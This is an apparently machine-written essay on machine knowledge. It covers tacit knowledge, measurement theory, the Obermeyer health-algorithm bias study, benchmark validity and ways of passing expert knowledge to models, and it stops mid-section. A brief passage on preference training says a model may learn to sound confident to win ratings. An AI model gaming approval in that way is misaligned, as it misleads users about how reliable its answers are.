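# Whether people can learn and verify what machine learning systems know

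## What does it mean to say that a machine has learned something?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs without writing the rules that turn input into output. People choose the general form of a calculation and leave some of its numbers open, and a procedure then adjusts those numbers until the calculation gives good answers on a set of examples. Practitioners call the finished calculation a model. Junk-mail filters and chess programs are built this way, and so are chatbots, which use large language models that take a stretch of text and predict what comes next. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. No person chose their values, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading through them.

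People can, in principle, find out what an ordinary program does by reading the code its programmers wrote. A trained model stores what it has learned from examples as numbers rather than readable code, and it is not obvious whether people can extract what it has learned or how they would check that it is right. Philosophers also disagree about whether to call it "knowledge".

### A model with two parameters

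A complete model can be small enough to work by hand. Suppose a mail filter takes in two features of each message. The first, a, is 1 if the message contains a link and 0 if it does not; b is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 otherwise. The data are these numbers for a pile of past messages, along with a label for each, recording whether a person judged it to be junk. The model computes:

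score = 2a − b

probability of junk = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The second formula squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0 gives one half and a large positive score gives nearly 1. A message with a link from a known sender has a = b = 1. Its score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability comes to 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Only four kinds of message are possible:

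| a (link) | b (known sender) | Score | Probability of junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The numbers 2 and −1 are the model's parameters, which stay the same for every message. The score is an activation, a number the model computes for a particular message on the way to its output. Large neural networks arrange many such calculations in layers, each feeding the next, so most of their activations are in intermediate layers and don't correspond to anything people have named.

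Training sets the parameters. It can start from arbitrary values and go through the labelled examples, moving each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. Suppose a message with a = b = 1 turns out not to be junk. The right answer was 0 and the model gave 0.73, an error of 0.73. A common rule multiplies that error by the feature's value and a small step size, then subtracts the result from the feature's parameter. With a step size of 0.1, the 2 becomes 1.927 and the −1 becomes −1.073, and the model now gives the same message 0.70. After many passes, the parameters settle where the corrections roughly cancel out, without anyone having stated a rule about links or address books.

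A model with enough parameters could do well on its training examples just by storing them. Developers therefore run a held-out test, in which they count the model's errors on labelled cases kept out of training. If the filter trains on 800 messages and then gets 190 of another 200 right, its owner has good reason to expect about 95% accuracy, but only on similar mail. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, retells a case from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) in which an image model recognised horses very well by relying on a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training data carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test could not expose the flaw.

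### Using, verifying and understanding

Someone who lets the filter move messages to a junk folder is using its output. Verifying the output means establishing that it is correct, for instance by opening the message and reading it. Understanding means grasping why something is true well enough to explain it and to deal with new cases. The three tend to occur together at school, which may be why people confuse them, but any of them can occur without the others.

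People with a junk folder ordinarily use its filter without understanding or verifying it. It is also possible to verify a claim without understanding where it came from or having any use for it. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how they were found. Similarly, an auditor can count a filter's errors on 200 held-out messages without ever seeing its formula. Understanding is also possible without use or verification. A reader who has followed the arithmetic above can explain why the model gives 0.73, and can work out that changing −1 to −3 would lower it to 0.27, but has no grounds for believing that 73 in 100 such messages are junk.

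In this last case, the reader understands the model but not necessarily its subject, since the formula doesn't explain why links are associated with junk mail. Similarly, when Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermark, they learned something about their model but nothing about horses.

Having the calculation is also different from understanding it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) observes that researchers already have the exact computation a network performs, and that nobody considers this enough to understand it. The paper draws a comparison with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped its entire nervous system, but the map has not given them a meaningful understanding of it. Each step inside a large network is about as hard as the sums above, but a person cannot survey billions of them. Philosophers call this inability opacity.

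### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

Philosophers were arguing about knowledge that is hard to put into words long before anyone trained a large neural network. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as swim or play chess. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his arguments. If acting intelligently always required consulting a truth first, then consulting that truth intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also thought that reading a list of truths to a stupid player would not make the player clever. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", he wrote, and inculcation is gradual.

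Other philosophers, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing that some particular way of moving is a way to swim. Critics object that a beginner can learn this fact when an instructor points to a swimmer and says "that is a way to swim", yet still be unable to swim. Intellectualists reply that the beginner must grasp the fact in a practical way, a notion their critics find obscure. One proposal, borrowed from computing, is that a system represents a task practically when it has the task broken down, as a program is, into the smallest steps the system can carry out.

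In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He called knowledge that we cannot put into words tacit, and had already given several examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how to keep a bicycle upright and still ride without trouble. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn a disease's textbook symptoms and still be unable to recognise it until they have practised at the bedside.

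Polanyi also drew on an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it. Polanyi answered the objection that people do manage to teach skills by arguing that instruction always leaves a gap, and that pupils who bridge it by their own effort discover something the teacher was unable to say.

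A model's parameters look more like a skill than a list of truths. They change gradually through practice on examples, and what they hold shows in the model's performance. *TACIT* (2026) makes this comparison for a network that solves mazes. The network trained on a million examples and contains no rule such as "avoid walls" and no procedure for tracing a path. The paper also compares the abrupt appearance of the solution, at a point it labels t = 0.70, to tacit knowledge becoming explicit. This second comparison is only a metaphor, because Polanyi was describing shifts in a person's awareness, and a sudden change in a network's output is not evidence of awareness.

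The comparison has other limits. An engineer can copy a file of parameters to a second computer, which then performs exactly as the first did, but nobody can copy a cyclist's balance into another cyclist. Know-how can therefore be passed between machines, and the gap that Polanyi described appears only when the learner is a person. Storing knowledge as numbers does not make it tacit either. Anyone can read the little mail filter's rule from its parameters: a link counts towards junk twice as heavily as a known sender counts against it. A large network is hard to read because it has so many parameters and each one contributes to many different outputs.

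Budding uses a narrower sense of "tacit", from the philosopher Martin Davies, that researchers can investigate by experiment. At one extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its correct answers alone don't show which rule describes it better. At the other extreme, the system stores a written rule and looks it up. Tacit knowledge lies in between. The system contains no written rule, but a single component is responsible for all the outputs that the rule covers. A model that had memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would lack such a component. To test whether a component plays this role, researchers can change it and see whether all the related answers change too.

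Davies argued in 1990 that neural networks could not meet this standard, because their internal pattern for a word like "coffee" varies with the surrounding words. Budding replies that language models give similar inputs similar patterns, and that similarity is enough. Budding's evidence is a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues altered parameters in an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed most answers to paraphrases of the question and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored.

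### Whether "knowledge" is the right word

Bai (2022) makes the most direct case for speaking of machine knowledge in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning*. The case rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say what makes the process reliable. A model that dependably gives correct outputs would then justify belief in them, however opaque it is. Bai identifies the main present form of machine knowledge as something like the full set of parameters of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Yet Bai concedes that machines are not knowers, since they lack self-awareness. This weakens the argument considerably, because the beliefs that reliabilism justifies here belong to the people who accept the output. The argument therefore supports the claim that people can gain knowledge through a model,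 but not that the model itself has knowledge.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by the ability to perform tasks across relevant domains. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people get from an inner model of how things behave. When they asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they substituted "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. This result is little evidence about later models, but it shows that one can test for the difference between the two kinds of knowledge by changing the words of a question while keeping the physics the same.

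Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in a 2024 letter, *LLMs don't know anything*, that models are tools and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They also argue that a person who sees green, yellow and red light recur on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, or what would make the sequence stop. This second argument seems stronger because it identifies something that a predictor may lack. But whether training on text leaves a model in that person's position is partly an empirical question, and calling the model a tool does not answer it.

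Shanahan (2022) takes a more qualified position in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argues that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human-written text. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing any fact about stars. Shanahan accepts that a model can be said to store or contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He also does not rule out that a larger system built around a language model could have beliefs, provided it can check its words against something outside itself. A system that looks things up and tests its own answers comes closer to meeting that condition than the simple chatbots of 2022 did.

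This dispute matters less for the practical questions than its intensity suggests. Travellers can learn a route from a map, although the map knows nothing, and anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, whatever produced the answer. Transfer means passing on what one party has learned so that the receiver does better on new cases without help. It requires only that a model contain something true that a person doesn't know, in a form the person can learn.

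### What people have and what machines have

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Lisa Schut, then a doctoral student at Oxford, describe what machines represent and what people represent as two overlapping sets, M and H. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both represent. H−M holds what only people represent, such as the meaning of a message, which the mail filter does not represent. M−H holds what only machines represent. Hewitt and colleagues trace this picture to 2022 work by Kim. In the lecture *Beyond interpretability* that year, Kim called for a language that would let people learn from AI.

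The usual candidate for M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack, is a move in Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues hold that the general idea behind the move is still not understood. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas about chess in the program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They count something as a concept if it helps with a task and another party can learn it, so they don't have to decide whether AlphaZero knows anything.

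The overlap between human and machine concepts may be smaller than it looks. Researchers once found a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and labelled it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues warn that such a label encourages people to assume that the activation matches the human concept of sentiment, which nobody has established. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its stronger play. Either the deeper layers rely less on those concepts or they hold them in a form that the detection method misses.

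People also disagree about whether M−H will shrink. Some expect it to, because the overlap between M and H has grown quickly as models have improved, and further growth should close the gap. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap only seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, and that machines that surpass people are likely to widen it. How a model is trained probably matters too. A language model starts from text that people wrote, so much of what it learns was already in H, whereas AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

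## What can be known by turning the world into numbers?

Anyone can write down a chess position without losing anything that matters to the game, so AlphaZero could learn chess from positions alone. Illness and heat are harder to write down. Someone has to decide how to record them, and a model trained on those records can learn only about what the records capture. Even if most junk mail arrived at night, the little mail filter couldn't learn this, however long it trained, because its data don't include the time.

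Recording more things would help with that problem, but not with the subtler problem that arithmetic may not hold for the things that the numbers describe.

### Which sums mean something

Water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is about 1.6 times 86. Neither ratio describes the water, because zero is an arbitrary point on both scales.

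The representational theory of measurement, which grew out of work by Patrick Suppes in the 1950s, is an account of which sums are legitimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, the theory defines measurement as assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. Rods are the standard example. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, and laying them end to end makes a combined rod. A rule L that gives each rod a number measures length if:

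L(a) > L(b) exactly when a is longer than b

L(a and b end to end) = L(a) + L(b)

Measuring length in numbers requires certain facts about rods to hold, and people can check them without a ruler. For instance, if rod a is longer than rod b and b is longer than rod c, then a must be longer than c. Where such facts hold, it makes sense to add lengths and to call one rod twice as long as another, and the only thing left to choose is the unit.

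Most things people want to measure don't allow so much. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information:

| Scale | Example | What the numbers record | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood groups coded 1 to 4 | Same or different | Any relabelling that keeps the groups apart |
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Order | Any change that keeps the order |
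| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
| Ratio | Metres | All of these, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number |

Ignoring the type of scale can reverse a conclusion. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. Two people in one group answer 1 and 7, which averages 4, and two people in another both answer 5, so the second group seems to agree more. But if the ratings record only order, we could just as legitimately replace every 7 with 20, and then the first group has the higher average, 10.5. A model that multiplies ratings by a parameter, as the mail filter does with its features, treats every step on the scale as the same size, and nothing in the training procedure checks whether that is true.

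The type of scale depends on how something is measured as well as on what is measured. Mohs ranked minerals by which could scratch which, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later tests that put hardness on a ratio scale. Philosophers still argue about what the representational theory achieves. Wolff (2023), in *The Philosophical Significance of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, calls it a landmark but finds it hard to say exactly what we learn from it about measurement. One limitation is that the theory begins with comparisons people can already make, as with the rods. It doesn't explain how anyone came to trust an instrument for something they could not compare directly.

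### Checking the first thermometer

Temperatures can't be laid end to end and compared as lengths can. Someone using a liquid thermometer observes the height of a column of liquid and infers the temperature from it. The philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* examines the difficulty this creates, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains it in steps. We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from an observable quantity Y using a law, X = f(Y). But to test that law, we would already have to know the values of X.

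Instrument makers could make a thermometer by marking the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then dividing the space between into equal parts. Thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Each is correct if its liquid expands evenly with temperature, but testing that seems to require a thermometer already known to be correct.

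In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on another thermometer. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to give a temperature exactly halfway between, or 40 on the 80-degree scale he used. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But his method assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

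In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a more modest test. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. Regnault needed no theory of heat for this, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. But the test did not show that air thermometers were right, since instruments can agree because they share an error.

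Even the fixed points used to calibrate thermometers needed checking. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and the water then did not boil until 112.2 °C. Boiling water works as a standard largely because water on Earth usually contains dissolved air.

Chang calls his way out of the circle epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They accepted the first thermoscopes, tubes of liquid without numbers, because these mostly agreed with that feeling, and then used them to correct it. For example, someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm bowl feels two conflicting temperatures, while a thermoscope in the bowl shows one steady level. Thermoscopes then helped establish the fixed points for numbered thermometers, and later stages continued the same way, each relying on the one before it and correcting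 some of its mistakes. This seems a good account of why we trust thermometers, but that trust comes from centuries of comparing independent instruments, and few of the records that models train on have a comparable history.

### What numbers allow and what they leave out

The main argument for quantification is that a shared instrument can settle disagreements that sensation can't, as the lukewarm bowl also shows. Strangers can compare numbers, add them up and check each other's work. Different police officers get about the same result from a breathalyser, which leaves less room for favouritism. Pooled records can also reveal small differences between groups that no single observer could notice.

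The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts these benefits in *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), but argues that getting them always means losing information. Data must make sense to people who don't know the context they came from, so collectors remove whatever depends on that context. A teacher's written comments can take account of what a particular student was trying to do, but a university can average grades across thousands of students because grades leave this out.

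Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* recounts how societies came to measure land in acres. An older unit, the hide, was the amount of land that would support a family. It reflected what the land was worth to people, but an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers and the effects of a drought. Measuring in acres requires much less local knowledge, so distant officials preferred it. Porter thinks officials like numbers partly because they can use them to deflect responsibility: "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide."

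Categories lose information too. The international classification of diseases distinguishes falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but groups together falls from trees, haystacks and embankments. Nguyen takes this example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who infer that the classification serves cities better than the countryside. Analysts also lose information when they convert unlike things into a common unit, which sociologists call commensuration. They can fairly easily put a figure on the time a new overpass will save drivers, but dividing a neighbourhood is much harder to quantify, so they tend to leave it out of the calculation.

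*The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a response published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, largely agrees with Nguyen but holds that some sorting of people into categories is necessary. Stephen Downes, a commentator on education, objects that the trade-off exists only for data pooled from many people in many settings, and that detailed data about one person in one setting can recover the context. Nguyen grants that the alternatives also have faults, since relying on local experts' judgement can allow corruption.

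Language models weaken one of Nguyen's points. He observes that a school database has a box for free comments but that nobody can aggregate what teachers write there. A language model can process thousands of these comments, though it learns only what teachers chose to write down. A computer can also store text as numbers without losing a letter, whereas a grade discards nearly everything about an essay. The loss Nguyen describes therefore comes from forms and categories rather than from numbers as such.

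### Measuring minds

Some critics doubt that certain things have amounts. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that other psychologists assign numbers to intelligence or anxiety without seriously testing whether these have the structure of a quantity. Anxiety might be like hardness on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals in order but without equal steps between the ranks.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychologists do have such tests. Their reply rests on models of how people answer questionnaires, the simplest of which is the Rasch model. If p is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, the model states that:

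log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

This is the same curve that the mail filter uses, so a person whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty has a 0.73 chance of getting it right. The formula predicts that the gap between two people, measured on the left-hand side, is the same for every question, hard or easy. Real answers that break this pattern would be evidence against the hypothesis that ability is a quantity of this kind. A good fit supports the hypothesis only indirectly, and it doesn't show which ability the questions measure.

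Psychologists treat that last problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a number measures what it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Citing Jacobs and Wallach (2021), it adds that the fairness and governance of AI systems also depend on accurate measurement. No single check establishes construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of evidence for it. An anxiety questionnaire, for example, should cover all the important aspects of anxiety. Its scores should rise and fall with those of other anxiety tests, and should not simply follow reading ability.

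Questionnaires that agree may share an error, just as thermometers may. Borsboom therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This definition is closer to what people mean when they say a test measures something, but it is much harder to show that a test meets it.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

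American health care offers a clear example of a number that failed to measure what its users needed. Hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example of this software. It calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

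The team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, with H for health, R for the risk score and E for the average, an unbiased score would satisfy:

E(H | R, Black) = E(H | R, White)

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

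The cause was the label, the quantity the developers had trained the software to predict, which was total medical spending. The score predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending had to underrate how sick they were. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic.

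To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fair threshold. They took the healthiest White patients above the cut-off and swapped them for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and looked at the 3% of held-out patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

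| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels look defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. Testing the original software on held-out cases would not have exposed the problem, because those cases would have had the same flawed label. Doctors did not correct much of it either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

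The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the company and the researchers changed the label to a mixture of predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health because it depends on diagnosis, and people who rarely see a doctor probably look healthier in the records than they are. If so, the true gap was larger than the study found. The case is evidence both for and against measurement, since the researchers discovered the bias by comparing one set of numbers with another.

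### What AI benchmarks measure

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and an answer counts as correct only if the final result is exactly right. Its creators present the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity concerns whether the score does measure that.

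In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The articles date from 2024 or earlier, and practice may have changed since.

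The review explains how a reasonable choice by exam writers can make a benchmark score misleading. When students can't use calculators, exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. If a benchmark borrows those questions, a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Models may also have been trained on the questions, which inflates their scores. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem changed performance considerably.

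One possible remedy is to combine many benchmarks and look for the underlying abilities using factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden factors. Kearns applied it to published scores of language models and found that the dominant factor mostly tracked the models' size. Similarly, if children of mixed ages were tested on spelling and throwing, their scores would correlate because older children do better at both, and it would be a mistake to name the shared factor "spelling ability". Larger models may be more capable in general, but then the factor adds little information beyond the parameter count.

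Kearns proposes a model in which a system's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method based on the relation between size and performance. These results are encouraging, but predicting scores well does not by itself show that a factor measures the ability it is named after.

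### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching adds one point to pupils' understanding and one to their test score, while an hour of drilling for the test adds three points to the score and nothing to understanding. A school that teaches for 40 hours adds 40 points to each, so the score is a perfect measure of understanding. If the government then rewards schools by score, the school may move ten of those hours to drilling. The score would rise to 60 and understanding would fall to 30, so the score would no longer be an accurate measure of understanding, even though the test is the same.

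The health software failed in a different way, because cost was a poor measure of illness even without patients or doctors gaming it. The two faults can also occur together. Nguyen recounts how Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, long rated them largely on how little they spent on overheads. A charity would be rated less favorably for hiring an expert on waterborne bacteria than for simply handing out more water filters. The rating measured good work poorly and gave charities a reason to stop hiring experts. Benchmarks are open to gaming too. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies' selective reporting of results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

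Goodhart's law is especially relevant to machine learning because training optimizes a system for a numerical target. Nguyen once asked a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined good art, and learned that they used Netflix data on viewing hours. A system trained on that target could easily learn to make art that is addictive instead of good. The researcher reasonably offered to use a better dataset if Nguyen could find one, but Nguyen doubts one will ever exist.

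### Whether data can be free of theory

Choosing a label is a human decision. Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, argues that prediction is only one use of knowledge, and that people also need concepts they can understand to frame problems and design interventions. Some people have hoped instead that enough data would make human ideas about a subject unnecessary. In 2008 the journalist Chris Anderson wrote in *Wired* that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", and that proposing and testing hypotheses was becoming obsolete. Boon considers what this would have meant for the study of gases. A machine given measurements of pressure, volume and temperature could have fitted a curve and predicted new cases, and nobody would have needed the gas laws or the idea of a molecule.

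A more direct objection to Anderson's claim is that data depend on theory. The gas data have columns for pressure, volume and temperature because people had already judged that these matter, and the temperature column depends on more than two centuries of argument about thermometers. Theory can also improve data. When Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight, some of the best measurements of the time conflicted with his proposal, and chemists corrected their techniques by assuming he was right.

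Measurements depend on some theory, but they can still test a theory if they don't rely on that same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The test seems circular, because reading temperature from the height of the mercury already assumes that mercury expands when heated. Experimenters can avoid this by calibrating the thermometer against a gas thermometer that doesn't rely on the same law.

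In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini accept part of Anderson's view. The procedure that adjusts a model's parameters requires no knowledge of the subject, and engineers can use the same one for cancer risk and for personal finance. But theory enters through the data, because biologists organise their databases by biological concepts, and a model trained on those databases absorbs the concepts without anyone intending it. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection".

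Deep learning has made machine learning less dependent on existing human theories, but has not ended that dependence. Researchers who predict psychiatric disorders from brain scans used to select features by hand, such as the thickness of the cortex, because neuroscience suggested they were relevant. Newer networks find their own features in the raw pixels. But the diagnoses they learn to predict still come from psychiatrists, so a network that matched every diagnosis would reproduce any mistakes in how psychiatry classifies mental illness.

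## How do people pass knowledge to machines, and how do they check that it arrived?

A network trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses receives their conclusions without their reasoning. In the 1970s, some AI researchers tried to give computers the reasoning too. They built expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. People could check such a program by reading its rules. The hard part was getting specialists to state those rules. Later methods made it much easier to pass knowledge to a machine, but harder to check what the machine had received.

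### Interviewing the expert

The work fell to knowledge engineers, who interviewed specialists and wrote down their judgement as if-then rules. Suppose a radiologist grades arthritis of the knee from X-rays and tells the engineer that severe cases have little space left between the bones. The engineer writes:

if the joint space is narrow, then the arthritis is severe

The engineer and the radiologist try the rule on old X-rays and find one that the radiologist had graded as mild, although the joint space is narrow. The radiologist looks again and explains that severe cases have bone spurs as well. The engineer adds that condition, and they move on to the next disagreement.

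Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the engineer's problems as acquiring knowledge, representing it, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. A program that applies rules can easily explain its reasoning by printing the rules it used, and an expert such as a radiologist can dispute any of them. Acquisition was the bottleneck because every rule had to come from slow interviews with experts. *Learning Linear Causal Models* cites Feigenbaum on this bottleneck and adds that many tasks have no expert to interview.

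*Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (Stefik and Conway, 1982) pointed out that the usual method assumes that the knowledge exists and that some expert can articulate it. Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge suggest that experts often can't. A radiologist may grade X-rays very well and still give a mistaken account of how they do it. The engineer's rules would then match what the radiologist said in the interview without capturing the skill.

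### Labels, demonstrations and ratings

Machine learning avoids interviewing experts by recording what they do instead of how they explain it. The simplest method is to collect labels. The radiologist grades thousands of X-rays, and training adjusts a model until its grades match. The radiologist never has to state a rule, but a grade of "severe" doesn't show whether it was based on the joint space or the bone spurs. The model may reach the same grade using something else in the picture, just as the horse-recognising model used the watermark.

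Demonstrations suit tasks that consist of many steps. To teach a car to steer, engineers can record what a driver sees and how the driver turns the wheel, then train a model to predict the steering from the view. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without one. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no driver demonstrated. Good drivers rarely drift towards a ditch, for example, so the recordings contain little about how to recover.

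Ratings are useful when people can recognise good work but can't easily produce it. Developers of language models show people two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. A second model learns to give each answer a score r, so that:

probability that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The curve used in the mail filter also converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people would choose one over the other. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore indicate which answers people would choose, but not why, or whether any of the answers is good. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

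A held-out test compares the outputs of any of these models with more labels, actions or choices from the same people. It can show that a model agrees with the radiologist on new X-rays, but not that it does so for the same reasons.

### Putting human concepts in the middle

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to recover some of the openness of expert systems without giving up training on examples. They split a network into two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and gives a score to each concept on a list that people have drawn up, such as "bone spurs". The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

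answer = f(g(x))

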